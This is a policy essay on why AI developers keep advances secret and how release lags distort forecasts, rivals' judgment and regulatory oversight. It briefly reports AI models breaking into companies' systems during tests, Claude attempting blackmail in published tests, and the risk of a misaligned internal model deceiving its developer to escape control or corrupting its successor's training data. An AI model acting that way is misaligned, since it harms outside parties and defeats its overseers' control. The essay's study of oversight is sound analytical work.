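| Type of advance | The fact | The method | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
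| Efficiency methods | Partly visible in lower prices | Hidden | Sold as part of cheaper models | High |
| Data recipes | Seldom discussed | Hidden | Sold as part of finished models | High |
| Reinforcement learning methods | Visible once the model is on sale | Hidden until a rival publishes | Sold, without the full reasoning text | Medium |
| General models | Announced at release | Mostly hidden | Sold within months | High |
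| Trading ability | Mentioned in general terms | Hidden | In-house only for specialised forecasting models | Medium |
| Cyberattack ability | Announced | Hidden | Vetted customers only | Medium |
| Automated AI research | Announced in outline | Hidden | Best version in-house | Low |

Efficiency methods are easy to hide because outsiders can't tell from a lower price whether a developer found a better method, bought cheaper chips or accepted a smaller profit. These methods are also valuable. Mertens and colleagues found that the computing power needed to reach a modest test score fell nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers, compared with 50-fold among major ones. They think such gains also help explain why models have become cheaper to run.

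A data recipe, the choice and mixture of material a model learns from, is at least as hard to infer from the product. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is harder to keep secret. Customers can see the new abilities it produces, rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, and DeepSeek published a working method with R1.

General models are the most likely to reach customers, because many people will pay for them and rivals soon offer something similar. This prediction would be less certain if the models' value in AI research grew faster than their sales. Trading ability is rated medium because no AI developer has been confirmed to withhold it. The rating would be high for trading firms.

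Profit is a poor guide to how developers will treat cyberattack ability. Many customers would pay for it, including some who would use it for crime, but a developer that sold it to anyone would risk lawsuits and government intervention. Limiting access to selected users, as with Mythos, keeps some of the revenue while reducing the danger.

A developer that has automated AI research can announce what the system has achieved but keep the system in-house, an option between full secrecy and sale. Suppose the announcement in the earlier example raised p from 0.1 to 0.12, because rivals would then know that such a system was possible. Expected exclusive value would fall from $5 billion to about $4.2 billion, so announcing would pay if b exceeded roughly $830 million, much less than the $3 billion that would justify selling. The confidence is low because a larger rise in p, or fear of a government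 takeover, could make complete secrecy better.

### Where the estimate fails

The estimate best matches developers' past behaviour on methods, such as OpenAI's withholding of GPT-4's training details and DeepMind's embargo. DeepSeek is the main exception, because it published its memory-saving design, which resembled the training method in the example. A large b could explain this, but outsiders can't measure b, so they could pick a value to fit almost any decision after the fact. To test the estimate fairly, they would have to set the numbers before knowing what a developer decided.

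The estimate was more clearly wrong when developers acted for safety reasons. OpenAI had little financial reason to withhold GPT-2. The first Mythos model was more like the coding model in the example, and according to the estimate, Anthropic should have sold it. Anthropic's delay in pretraining a later model fits the estimate even less well, because the estimate gives no reason to delay an advance.

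Fear of lawsuits can also lead developers to keep even an ordinary data recipe secret, while a disclosure rule like the one the SEC applied to D. E. Shaw could force them to reveal an advance no matter how large vₛ/pₛ was.

Other misses have more ordinary causes, such as the cost of running GPT-4.5 and engineering trouble with Meta's largest Llama 4 model. An outsider who assumed that a withheld model must be valuable would have set v far too high in both cases. There is hardly any record to check for trading ability and automated AI research, since a developer that successfully hid either one would not appear in it.

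## What hidden advances do to forecasts and to rivals' judgment

People outside the AI companies measure progress mainly by testing the models they can access. When developers release models late, those measurements are out of date, and so are the forecasts based on them.

### How a release lag distorts what outsiders measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the time horizon, a widely used measure of ability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert two hours. The measure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

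Suppose the time horizon doubles every d months, and outsiders see each model L months after its developer first has it. The developer's best model is then ahead of the best one outsiders have seen by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Since 2024 the time horizon has doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 1.4 during a two-month lag and 5.7 during a ten-month lag, the upper estimate for OpenAI's o1.

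When progress is steady, a constant lag of L months does not distort the measured pace, because outsiders see the same curve L months late. If progress speeds up, they see the old pace for another L months, and the same lag hides more progress than before. If the doubling time fell to two months, for example, a two-month lag would hide a factor of 2.

A growing release lag makes progress look slower than it is. For example, the time horizon of a developer's models might double every four months for a year while the release lag grows from two months to eight. The developer then releases a newer model, which cuts the lag back to two months.

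| | Release lag | Developer's best model | Best model outsiders have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 2 months | 8 hours | 5.7 hours |
| End of the year | 8 months | 64 hours | 16 hours |
| Just after the new release | 2 months | 64 hours | 45 hours |

Outsiders see only six months of progress in twelve, so they would estimate a doubling time of eight months instead of four. The new release then looks like a sudden 2.8-fold jump, although progress inside the company was steady.

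Measurement adds delay and error. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model and skips some releases. By mid-2026, its tasks no longer gave reliable results for time horizons above 16 hours, so it could not have distinguished a 45-hour time horizon from a 64-hour one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

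Doubling the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The formula therefore gives the error in the time horizon, but how much ability that error represents depends on where the models are on the scale.

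### What inside access is worth

Buck estimated that inside access is worth about 2.5 months of foresight. The estimate came from a thought experiment about choosing between a job at a leading developer and a crystal ball that shows what an outsider would know some months later.

To reach that number, Buck considered what employees know about safety work, model capabilities and training methods. Safety work mattered most. Little is public, for example, about how companies train a model's character or fix the misbehaviour they find. Early knowledge of capabilities came second, and training methods came last because few secret methods seemed important for safety.

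The estimate is low partly because employees learn the secrets of only one company, and not all of those. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Employees can also misjudge what they have. The success of ChatGPT surprised even people who had worked on it.

Nobody has measured any of this, and Buck asked company staff for their views only informally. The 2.5 months can't be used as L in the formula, because much of the value comes from knowledge of safety work. Someone interested only in capabilities might gain less than 2.5 months while companies release quickly, and far more if one of them is holding back a strong model.

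Buck expects the advantage to grow if one company pulls ahead and can delay its releases. Gossip might also stop, and each month of delay would hide more progress because AI would be speeding up the research.

Anthropic gave outside assessors access to non-public information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company's scores on a benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). They thought AI had probably caused much of the speed-up but had no decisive evidence.

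Five days after the assessment appeared, a group of outside forecasters published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. All of them now thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

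One summary of inside information therefore moved some well-informed forecasts by a year or more. This is consistent with the 2.5-month estimate, because a small change in the estimated pace of progress can move the expected date of a distant event a lot. But the new forecasts rest on an uncertain number. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

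Other forecasters can't easily check that number either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The assessors could still publish their main conclusions about risk. Outsiders learned roughly how fast Anthropic was moving but little about why, which they need to know to judge whether the pace will last.

### How much of the recent forecast error comes from secrecy

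Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but also predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

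Hidden models could account for some of this. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, would be 32% at the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Anyone who knew in August what would be public in December would have seen that the prediction was far too low. But they would have needed to know four months ahead, which is more than Buck's estimate allows, and the models that scored 40% may not have existed in August.

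Over longer periods, misjudging the pace of progress distorts a forecast more than a release lag does. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, but a forecaster assumes seven, the older estimate. Over 16 months the horizon grows 16-fold, while the forecaster expects a factor of 4.9. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3.3, compared with 1.4 for a two-month release lag alone. With both errors, it is too low by a factor of 4.6.

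Todd blames misinterpretation of the public data. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so many of the forecasts assumed a pace between the old and the new. Todd had also misread how benchmark scores rise. When ability grows steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate. This is fairly good evidence that the public data had been sufficient and the interpretation was wrong.

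The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. A release lag of months cannot explain an error of nearly 28 years.

Company leaders' forecasts may have been more accurate because they had seen unreleased models. But some outsiders also forecast well. The scenario *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, according to Todd, though most people considered it extreme when it appeared in 2025. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Its authors worked outside the companies, although one of them, Kokotajlo, had previously worked at OpenAI.

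A survey by Anthropic compares insiders and outsiders more directly. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of these staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

If secret models explained this gap, staff should also have rated AI's existing abilities higher. But the two groups largely agreed about the present, according to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The test is coarse, because the survey asked about only eight tasks, ranging from everyday emails to Nobel-level discoveries. An unreleased model could be much better than the public ones without changing anyone's answer on most of these tasks. Staff who knew about such a model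 might also have answered with only public models in mind.

Experience of using AI is a simpler explanation, and the one the researchers favour. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Someone who works this way every day may expect rapid progress without knowing any secrets. People who believe in AI's future are also more likely to join an AI company, and owning its shares gives them another reason for optimism.

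The public's expectations can also change quickly without inside information. When the polling firm repeated its questions in September with 7,613 US adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, according to the Korean summary. AI solved the Millennium problem that same month, but we can't tell from the survey whether the news caused the rise.

### Signs that outsiders can watch

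Outsiders can look for indirect evidence of a developer's unannounced progress. Computing power is the hardest to hide, because other companies make and sell the chips. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers use. It also found that the total computing power of the TPUs, Google's AI chips, that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Such figures put an upper limit on estimates of how large a training run can be, but they don't show what the chips are doing. A data centre uses electricity whether it is answering customers' questions or training a secret model. Outsiders need to know how a developer divides its computing between these uses. Anthropic now proposes to report this, along with two other things, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Even then, a secret method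 that halves the computing needed for training would not show up in the total, because the developer could run the same number of chips and get more from them.

Job advertisements show what work a company still needs people for. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's advertisements daily. Wilmers and colleagues found that at Anthropic, the share of junior technical posts fell as AI agents did more of the work, and that hiring managers put more weight on judgment than on technical expertise. An outsider who saw the same change in another company's advertisements might suspect that its AI had improved. But a company may also hire fewer juniors to save money, or because it has grown large enough to attract experienced people.

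The use of AI by a developer's own researchers is closer to what forecasters want to know. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This can't last long, since a year of monthly doubling would be a 4,000-fold increase. The figure also measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they work, and staff who pay nothing for an agent may give it tasks of little value.

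Results credited to unreleased models are the strongest of these signs, because they prove that a capability exists. The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 showed the least its hidden model could do, but outsiders could not tell how much more it could do, because a developer chooses what to show. Outsiders also need to know the number of attempts, and the manuscripts would have looked more impressive if nobody had known that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. A developer that publishes only its successes can make an unreliable model look reliable, and one that publishes nothing gives no evidence either way.

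Share prices are probably the weakest sign of a hidden advance. A well-kept secret shouldn't affect the price at all. If insiders bought a developer's shares, the price would rise before any announcement, but the law restricts such trading, and the price also reflects interest rates, sales and rumours. At a company as large as Google, the effect of even an important advance might be hard to distinguish from that of its other businesses.

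These signs are more useful together. A hidden advance would become more likely if a developer's computing grew much faster than its sales, its researchers' use of AI rose sharply and its releases stopped. Each change has an innocent explanation, but several such explanations would have to be true at once to account for all three.

### What rivals can see

Developers know more about each other than the public does. Buck often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. But developers still misjudge their positions relative to rivals. OpenAI underestimated its lead in reasoning models. DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most employees of American developers had expected, so they had probably overestimated their companies' lead.

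Release lags can produce both mistakes. Suppose two equally advanced developers each hold their models back for six months. If each compares its own unreleased model with the other's latest release, both will think they are six months ahead. Each could correct for this if it knew the other's lag, but the lag is secret. A developer that overestimates the lag at ten months will conclude that it is four months behind.

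Game theorists have studied whether better information would make such a race safer. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model developers competing to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

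A developer values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

This table shows the model's safety levels for two developers, where 1 is the maximum level and Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. The risks are averages for e = 0.5.

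| What each developer knows | Winner's safety level | Risk if capabilities vary widely (μ = 2) | Risk if they vary little (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ/(2e) | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | c/(1 + e) | 19% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | Δ/e | 23% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues warned that danger grows as developers learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The column for μ = 2 shows why. A developer that knows nothing about these capabilities has little to gain by cutting safety, because chance differences in capability will probably decide the race. Once developers learn that the race is close, each has reason to make a small cut in safety, because it could decide who wins.

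But real developers know roughly what their own models can do, so disclosure moves them from the second row of the table to the third. That raises the risk from 19% to 23% when capabilities vary widely and lowers it from 78% to 67% when they vary little. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also treats the effect of information as dependent on the conditions of the race.

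The averages hide large differences between close and uneven races. With e = 0.5 and both capabilities known, a leader with an advantage of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A leader with an advantage of 0.5 or more can be completely safe and still win. Disclosure therefore helps most when a developer is rushing because it doesn't know how far ahead it is, and does the most harm when two developers who each thought they had a comfortable lead find out that they are level.

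The result depends heavily on the assumption that the more advanced developer wins everything, however small its lead. If a small lead only improved the odds, or if the loser could still run a profitable business, a developer that learned the race was close would have less reason to cut safety. The model also assumes that safety work always slows development. Some safety work makes an AI system more useful to customers, and a developer would keep doing that work under pressure.

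Capabilities are fixed in the model, so learning about a rival changes only how much risk a developer takes. In practice, the developer might also raise more money, copy the rival's approach or try to steal its AI model. These responses would narrow the gap and make the race more dangerous. A developer that learns its rival is far ahead might instead stop racing or negotiate.

Developers in the model also believe what they learn. In reality, a leading developer would benefit if its rivals overestimated its lead, because they might stop trying to overtake it and it could then be more careful. Rivals know this, so they have reason to doubt an announcement that nobody outside the company has checked.

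## What hidden advances do to oversight

Regulators depend on what developers tell them, and many AI rules require a report only when a developer releases a model. A developer that keeps its best model in-house may therefore have the most capable AI in the world without having to publish a report on it.

### Harm before release

An AI model can do harm while only its developer is using it, because the developer gives it access to computers, code and sometimes the internet. This makes release a less suitable point to start regulating AI models than products like cars, which can't hurt the public until they leave the factory, even though release is visible and has a clear date. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a Google cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing credentials.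 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

Some harms would be harder to notice if a developer kept a model secret. Developers increasingly use their models to write research code and produce training data. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a misaligned or compromised model used this way could distort safety research, put exploitable flaws in software or corrupt its successor's training data. The damage could then reach the public through a later model that the developer releases. Thieves could also steal the unreleased model, or a few insiders could misuse it, without anyone outside knowing it exists.

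Rules that apply only at release probably create only a small incentive for secrecy, even though a developer can avoid them by not releasing a model. The coding model in the earlier example was worth $2 billion if sold and $500 million if kept secret. If compliance delayed the sale by three months while rivals kept catching up, the developer would lose about half of the $2 billion but would still make more by selling. The larger problem is that these rules don't cover models that developers would have kept in-house anyway.

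### What developers have to report now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover risks from internal use and describe how the company protects unreleased model weights, according to Brookings.

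The law also requires a transparency report on each new model, but the report is not due until the developer makes the model available, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For models in internal use, a large developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

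Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain these reports through California's public records law, but the state can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

Suppose a developer starts using a model in January and releases it in November. The state could receive three summaries of the model's risks before the public gets its first report. If the developer never releases the model, the public gets no report. Even the state may learn little about the model's abilities, since the summaries concern catastrophic risk. A model that greatly speeds up ordinary research might appear in them only briefly, and a method that halves the cost of training need not appear.

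The definition of an incident is also narrow. It mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, as well as cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody might not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows the California law. Large developers will send summaries of internal-use risks every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that they will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Each report must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

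The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not, according to Tech Policy Press. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they release it. The report has to explain how they have used the model, including to develop other models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the report also outlines how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The AI Office could therefore learn of an unreleased model from the report on a released one.

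| Rule | What the developer reports | Who receives it | When | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Transparency report | Public | By release | No |
| SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risks | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months | Yes |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Yes |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Summary of internal-use risks | New state office | Every three months | Yes |
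| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | New state office | 72 hours | Yes |
| EU code | Model report | AI Office | By release | Only indirectly |
| EU code | Serious incidents | AI Office | 2–15 days, depending on severity | Disputed |

### The European inquiry and the research exemption

The summer break-ins have become the first test of how far the European rules reach. The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July. In October the AI Office asked both companies for information because it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

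As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the rules. It can also fine a company for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. This power matters for secrecy because a developer may have to answer questions about a model even while it disputes that the Act covers the model.

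The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system on the market or into service. It also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the break-ins, because both happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

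Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes reconciling the provisions by reading the Act to exclude testing done before anyone uses a model in-house. The Act would then apply once the developer starts using the model, unless the model's only purpose is scientific research. This reading rests mainly on the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". A model that staff use only in San Francisco would be harder to bring under this definition, though Pistillo also considers other ways the Act could apply, such as when a system's output is used in Europe.

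A developer that uses an unreleased model to build its next commercial model has a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one, so the Act's exemption for scientific research seems unlikely to cover this use. The preamble also exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. That exemption may not apply either, because code for the next commercial model is plausibly essential to a product.

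Models that the developer later releases are easier to cover, because the code of practice requires signatories to manage risks throughout a covered model's life, including its development. OpenAI's internal-only research model is harder to cover. If the Commission decides that such models fall outside the Act, a developer that never releases its best model will have to give European regulators much less information about it.

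### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic took on further disclosure duties when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under US securities law, a company's prospectus must describe the main risks of the investment. Buyers can sue if it omits a material fact that the law required or that they needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Once listed, a company must file regular financial reports and announce certain events within days. A 2023 SEC rule added material cybersecurity incidents to those events, and the theft of a leading model's weights would probably qualify.

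US law does not require a listed company to reveal everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, but only over silence that makes something the company said misleading. A listed developer can therefore usually stay silent about an unreleased model, but it can't tell investors that its best model is the one on sale when it has a much better one.

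Listing also makes selective disclosure harder. The earlier estimate allowed for a developer that tells a few investors about a secret system in confidence. A listed company can generally do this only if the investors agree to keep the information confidential, and they can't trade on it. Employees who know about an important unreleased model can't trade on that knowledge either. A developer that keeps selling new shares can keep less secret, because each sale brings new disclosure duties.

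Securities disclosure rules protect investors, so they are a poor substitute for safety reporting. A danger that falls mainly on outsiders may not affect the share price enough to be material. If a secret advance makes a company more valuable than investors think, the secrecy mostly hurts shareholders who sell too early, and securities law can permit that as long as the company hasn't misled them.

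### Proposals for regular reports on internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internally deployed models every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Their definition covers models that do work such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems. A model also sold to the public still counts, because it may have more access and fewer safeguards inside the company.

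The proposed questions cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. For example, developers would say how long models work without human direction and which uses they prohibit. To limit the burden, Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer watch for, and how will it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
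- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about abilities is the most useful for detecting hidden advances. A regulator could learn from an honest answer how far a developer's best model is ahead of what it sells. The full list also includes a question about what share of the computing used to run AI internally goes to these models. A sudden rise in that share could show that AI is doing more of the research. But the list covers very little about training methods, so developers could comply and still keep most of their technical secrets.

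Delaney and colleagues (2026) also propose tying reports to a developer's safety case, its written argument that a model is safe to use. The developer would update its report when a change undermined that argument, and a large jump in ability would require a longer report than a quarter with little change. This would reduce routine paperwork, but the developer would have to recognise and admit that its own argument had failed. Charnock and colleagues would therefore also require reports on new uses that the developer thinks its safety case already covers.

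One proposal is to publish a general summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Financial regulation has long worked this way. A fund can ask the SEC to delay publishing some holdings on Form 13F, and large hedge fund managers file Form PF, a confidential report on matters such as borrowing.

Financial regulators can check much of what they receive, because every trade has a counterparty and usually leaves records with a broker or an exchange. A developer that runs a model in its own data centre has no counterparty, so California's Office of Emergency Services can read a summary of the model's risks but has few independent records to compare it with.

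### Trade-secret exemptions and the incentive to invent

Companies object that disclosure will weaken their incentive to invent, and lawmakers have partly accepted this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York requires developers to justify the redactions and keep records. California lets developers decide initially what to redact, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years.

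Companies use such exemptions in hydraulic fracturing, which involves pumping fluid underground to crack rock and release oil or gas. Some US states require companies to tell regulators what is in the fluid, except for ingredients that they can show to be trade secrets. *Keeping Invention Confidential* (Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, 2025) covers wells in these states from 2014 to 2018. In 2016 a federal law strengthened protection against trade secret theft without changing what the states required companies to disclose. Companies then claimed substantially more secrets, and the secret ingredients became more novel.

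The wells with secret ingredients were also more productive on average, so the secrecy claims were probably not just a way to avoid scrutiny. But companies might have used their best fluids at their best sites, which would make the secrets look more valuable than they were.

The increase in novelty partly supports the companies' objection, since stronger protection may have encouraged them to try new ingredients. But Cunningham and Kapacinskaite found that the law did little to increase the extra productivity associated with secret ingredients. The companies may already have had enough reason to develop valuable fluids.

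AI developers may claim more exemptions from disclosure rules when courts protect secrets better, even if the rules don't change. A regulator that never challenges those claims would gradually receive less information. The SEC, by contrast, reviewed funds' requests to hide holdings and refused about one in six.

The cost to the developer also depends on who receives the information. The training method in the earlier example was worth $200 million as a secret, when rivals had a 10% chance of matching it each month. Suppose a confidential report to a regulator raises this chance to 11%, because officials sometimes leak. The method would then be worth about $182 million, or 9% less. Publishing it would cut its value to $40 million, before counting any benefit to the developer's reputation. The objection is therefore much stronger against publishing methods than against confidential reports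 on a model's abilities and risks.

### Thieves, hostile states and dangerous methods

Thieves could learn from a report on a secret model what to steal and what defences protect it. Confidential filing reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, stole companies' unpublished earnings announcements and traded on them. A government office that held detailed reports on every leading developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

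Computer security researchers have argued about a similar problem for decades. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a good design can slow an attacker down, but they object to relying on secrecy because hidden systems get less scrutiny and their owners may trust them too much.

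Security researchers have developed a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes it after the company has had time to fix it. AI developers have tried something similar with outside testers. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards, and used the results to strengthen those safeguards.

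The comparison with computer security works well for safeguards, which a developer can repair, but less well for the model itself. A developer can't patch a stolen copy of a model or make people forget a method for designing a dangerous pathogen. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that fears of an existential threat from AI have no counterpart in computer security. They mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better guide for AI because biological vulnerabilities are also hard to fix.

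Disclosure can spread dangerous knowledge even when it leaves out the method. For example, rivals found it easier to build reasoning models once they knew that OpenAI had succeeded. Charnock and colleagues also warn that news that a developer has moved much of its computing to internal research could prompt competitors to do the same. They suggest publishing only general figures and giving the details to regulators. A regulator may need to know that a dangerous capability exists and how the developer is containing it, but seldom needs to know how to reproduce it.

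Having to report unfavourable findings, even confidentially, may discourage developers from looking for them. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report, although its published framework has to explain how it assesses such risks. A rule that specifies which tests to run would make this avoidance harder but would go out of date faster.

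### Safety research that stays inside

Developers also hold back research on how to make AI safe. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work. Many of the reasons are ordinary, such as the time it takes to write papers and results that are too minor to publish. But some safety work also improves performance, so publishing it would help competitors. For example, methods that help people supervise AI on difficult tasks can also make a model better at those tasks.

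The earlier estimate implies that developers should publish most pure safety research. A technique that prevents a catastrophe protects its inventor even when a competitor uses it, so the inventor loses little by sharing it and may benefit directly. Developers have more reason for secrecy when customers will pay for the result. For example, a method that stops coding agents from taking shortcuts makes a product more reliable, and its owner may not want rivals to have it. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that makers of self-driving cars keep crash data to themselves partly because they treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

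Bad publicity also discourages openness. After Anthropic published tests in which Claude attempted blackmail, many news stories presented the behavior as a problem with Claude, although other companies may not have published comparable tests.

When developers keep safety research to themselves, others may repeat the work or train stronger models without it. Regulators also can't judge whether a company is following the best available practice if that practice is secret. A disclosure rule could treat safety methods differently from training methods, but somebody would have to classify research that serves both purposes. The developers know the most about that research, but they would have a stake in how it is classified.

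### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a company's report is incomplete. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, recommends a "trust but verify" approach. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call for whistleblower protection, legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They argue that these measures can reveal information developers would not publish themselves.

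SB 53 gives some of this protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The law's special protection may not cover an engineer on another team who knows about a powerful secret model. It also may not cover someone who reports only that the model exists, because having one isn't illegal. The employees who described stronger unreleased models to Axios in November 2026 did so anonymously.

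Protection from dismissal may also be too little for someone with a lot of money at stake. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in successful cases, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. SB 53 offers no reward. Its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, less than the starting pay of some AI researchers. European fines could support much larger rewards. For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, and 10% of that is $150 million. But large rewards might attract weak claims, and would make staff more wary of sharing information with one another.

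### Checking that a report is complete

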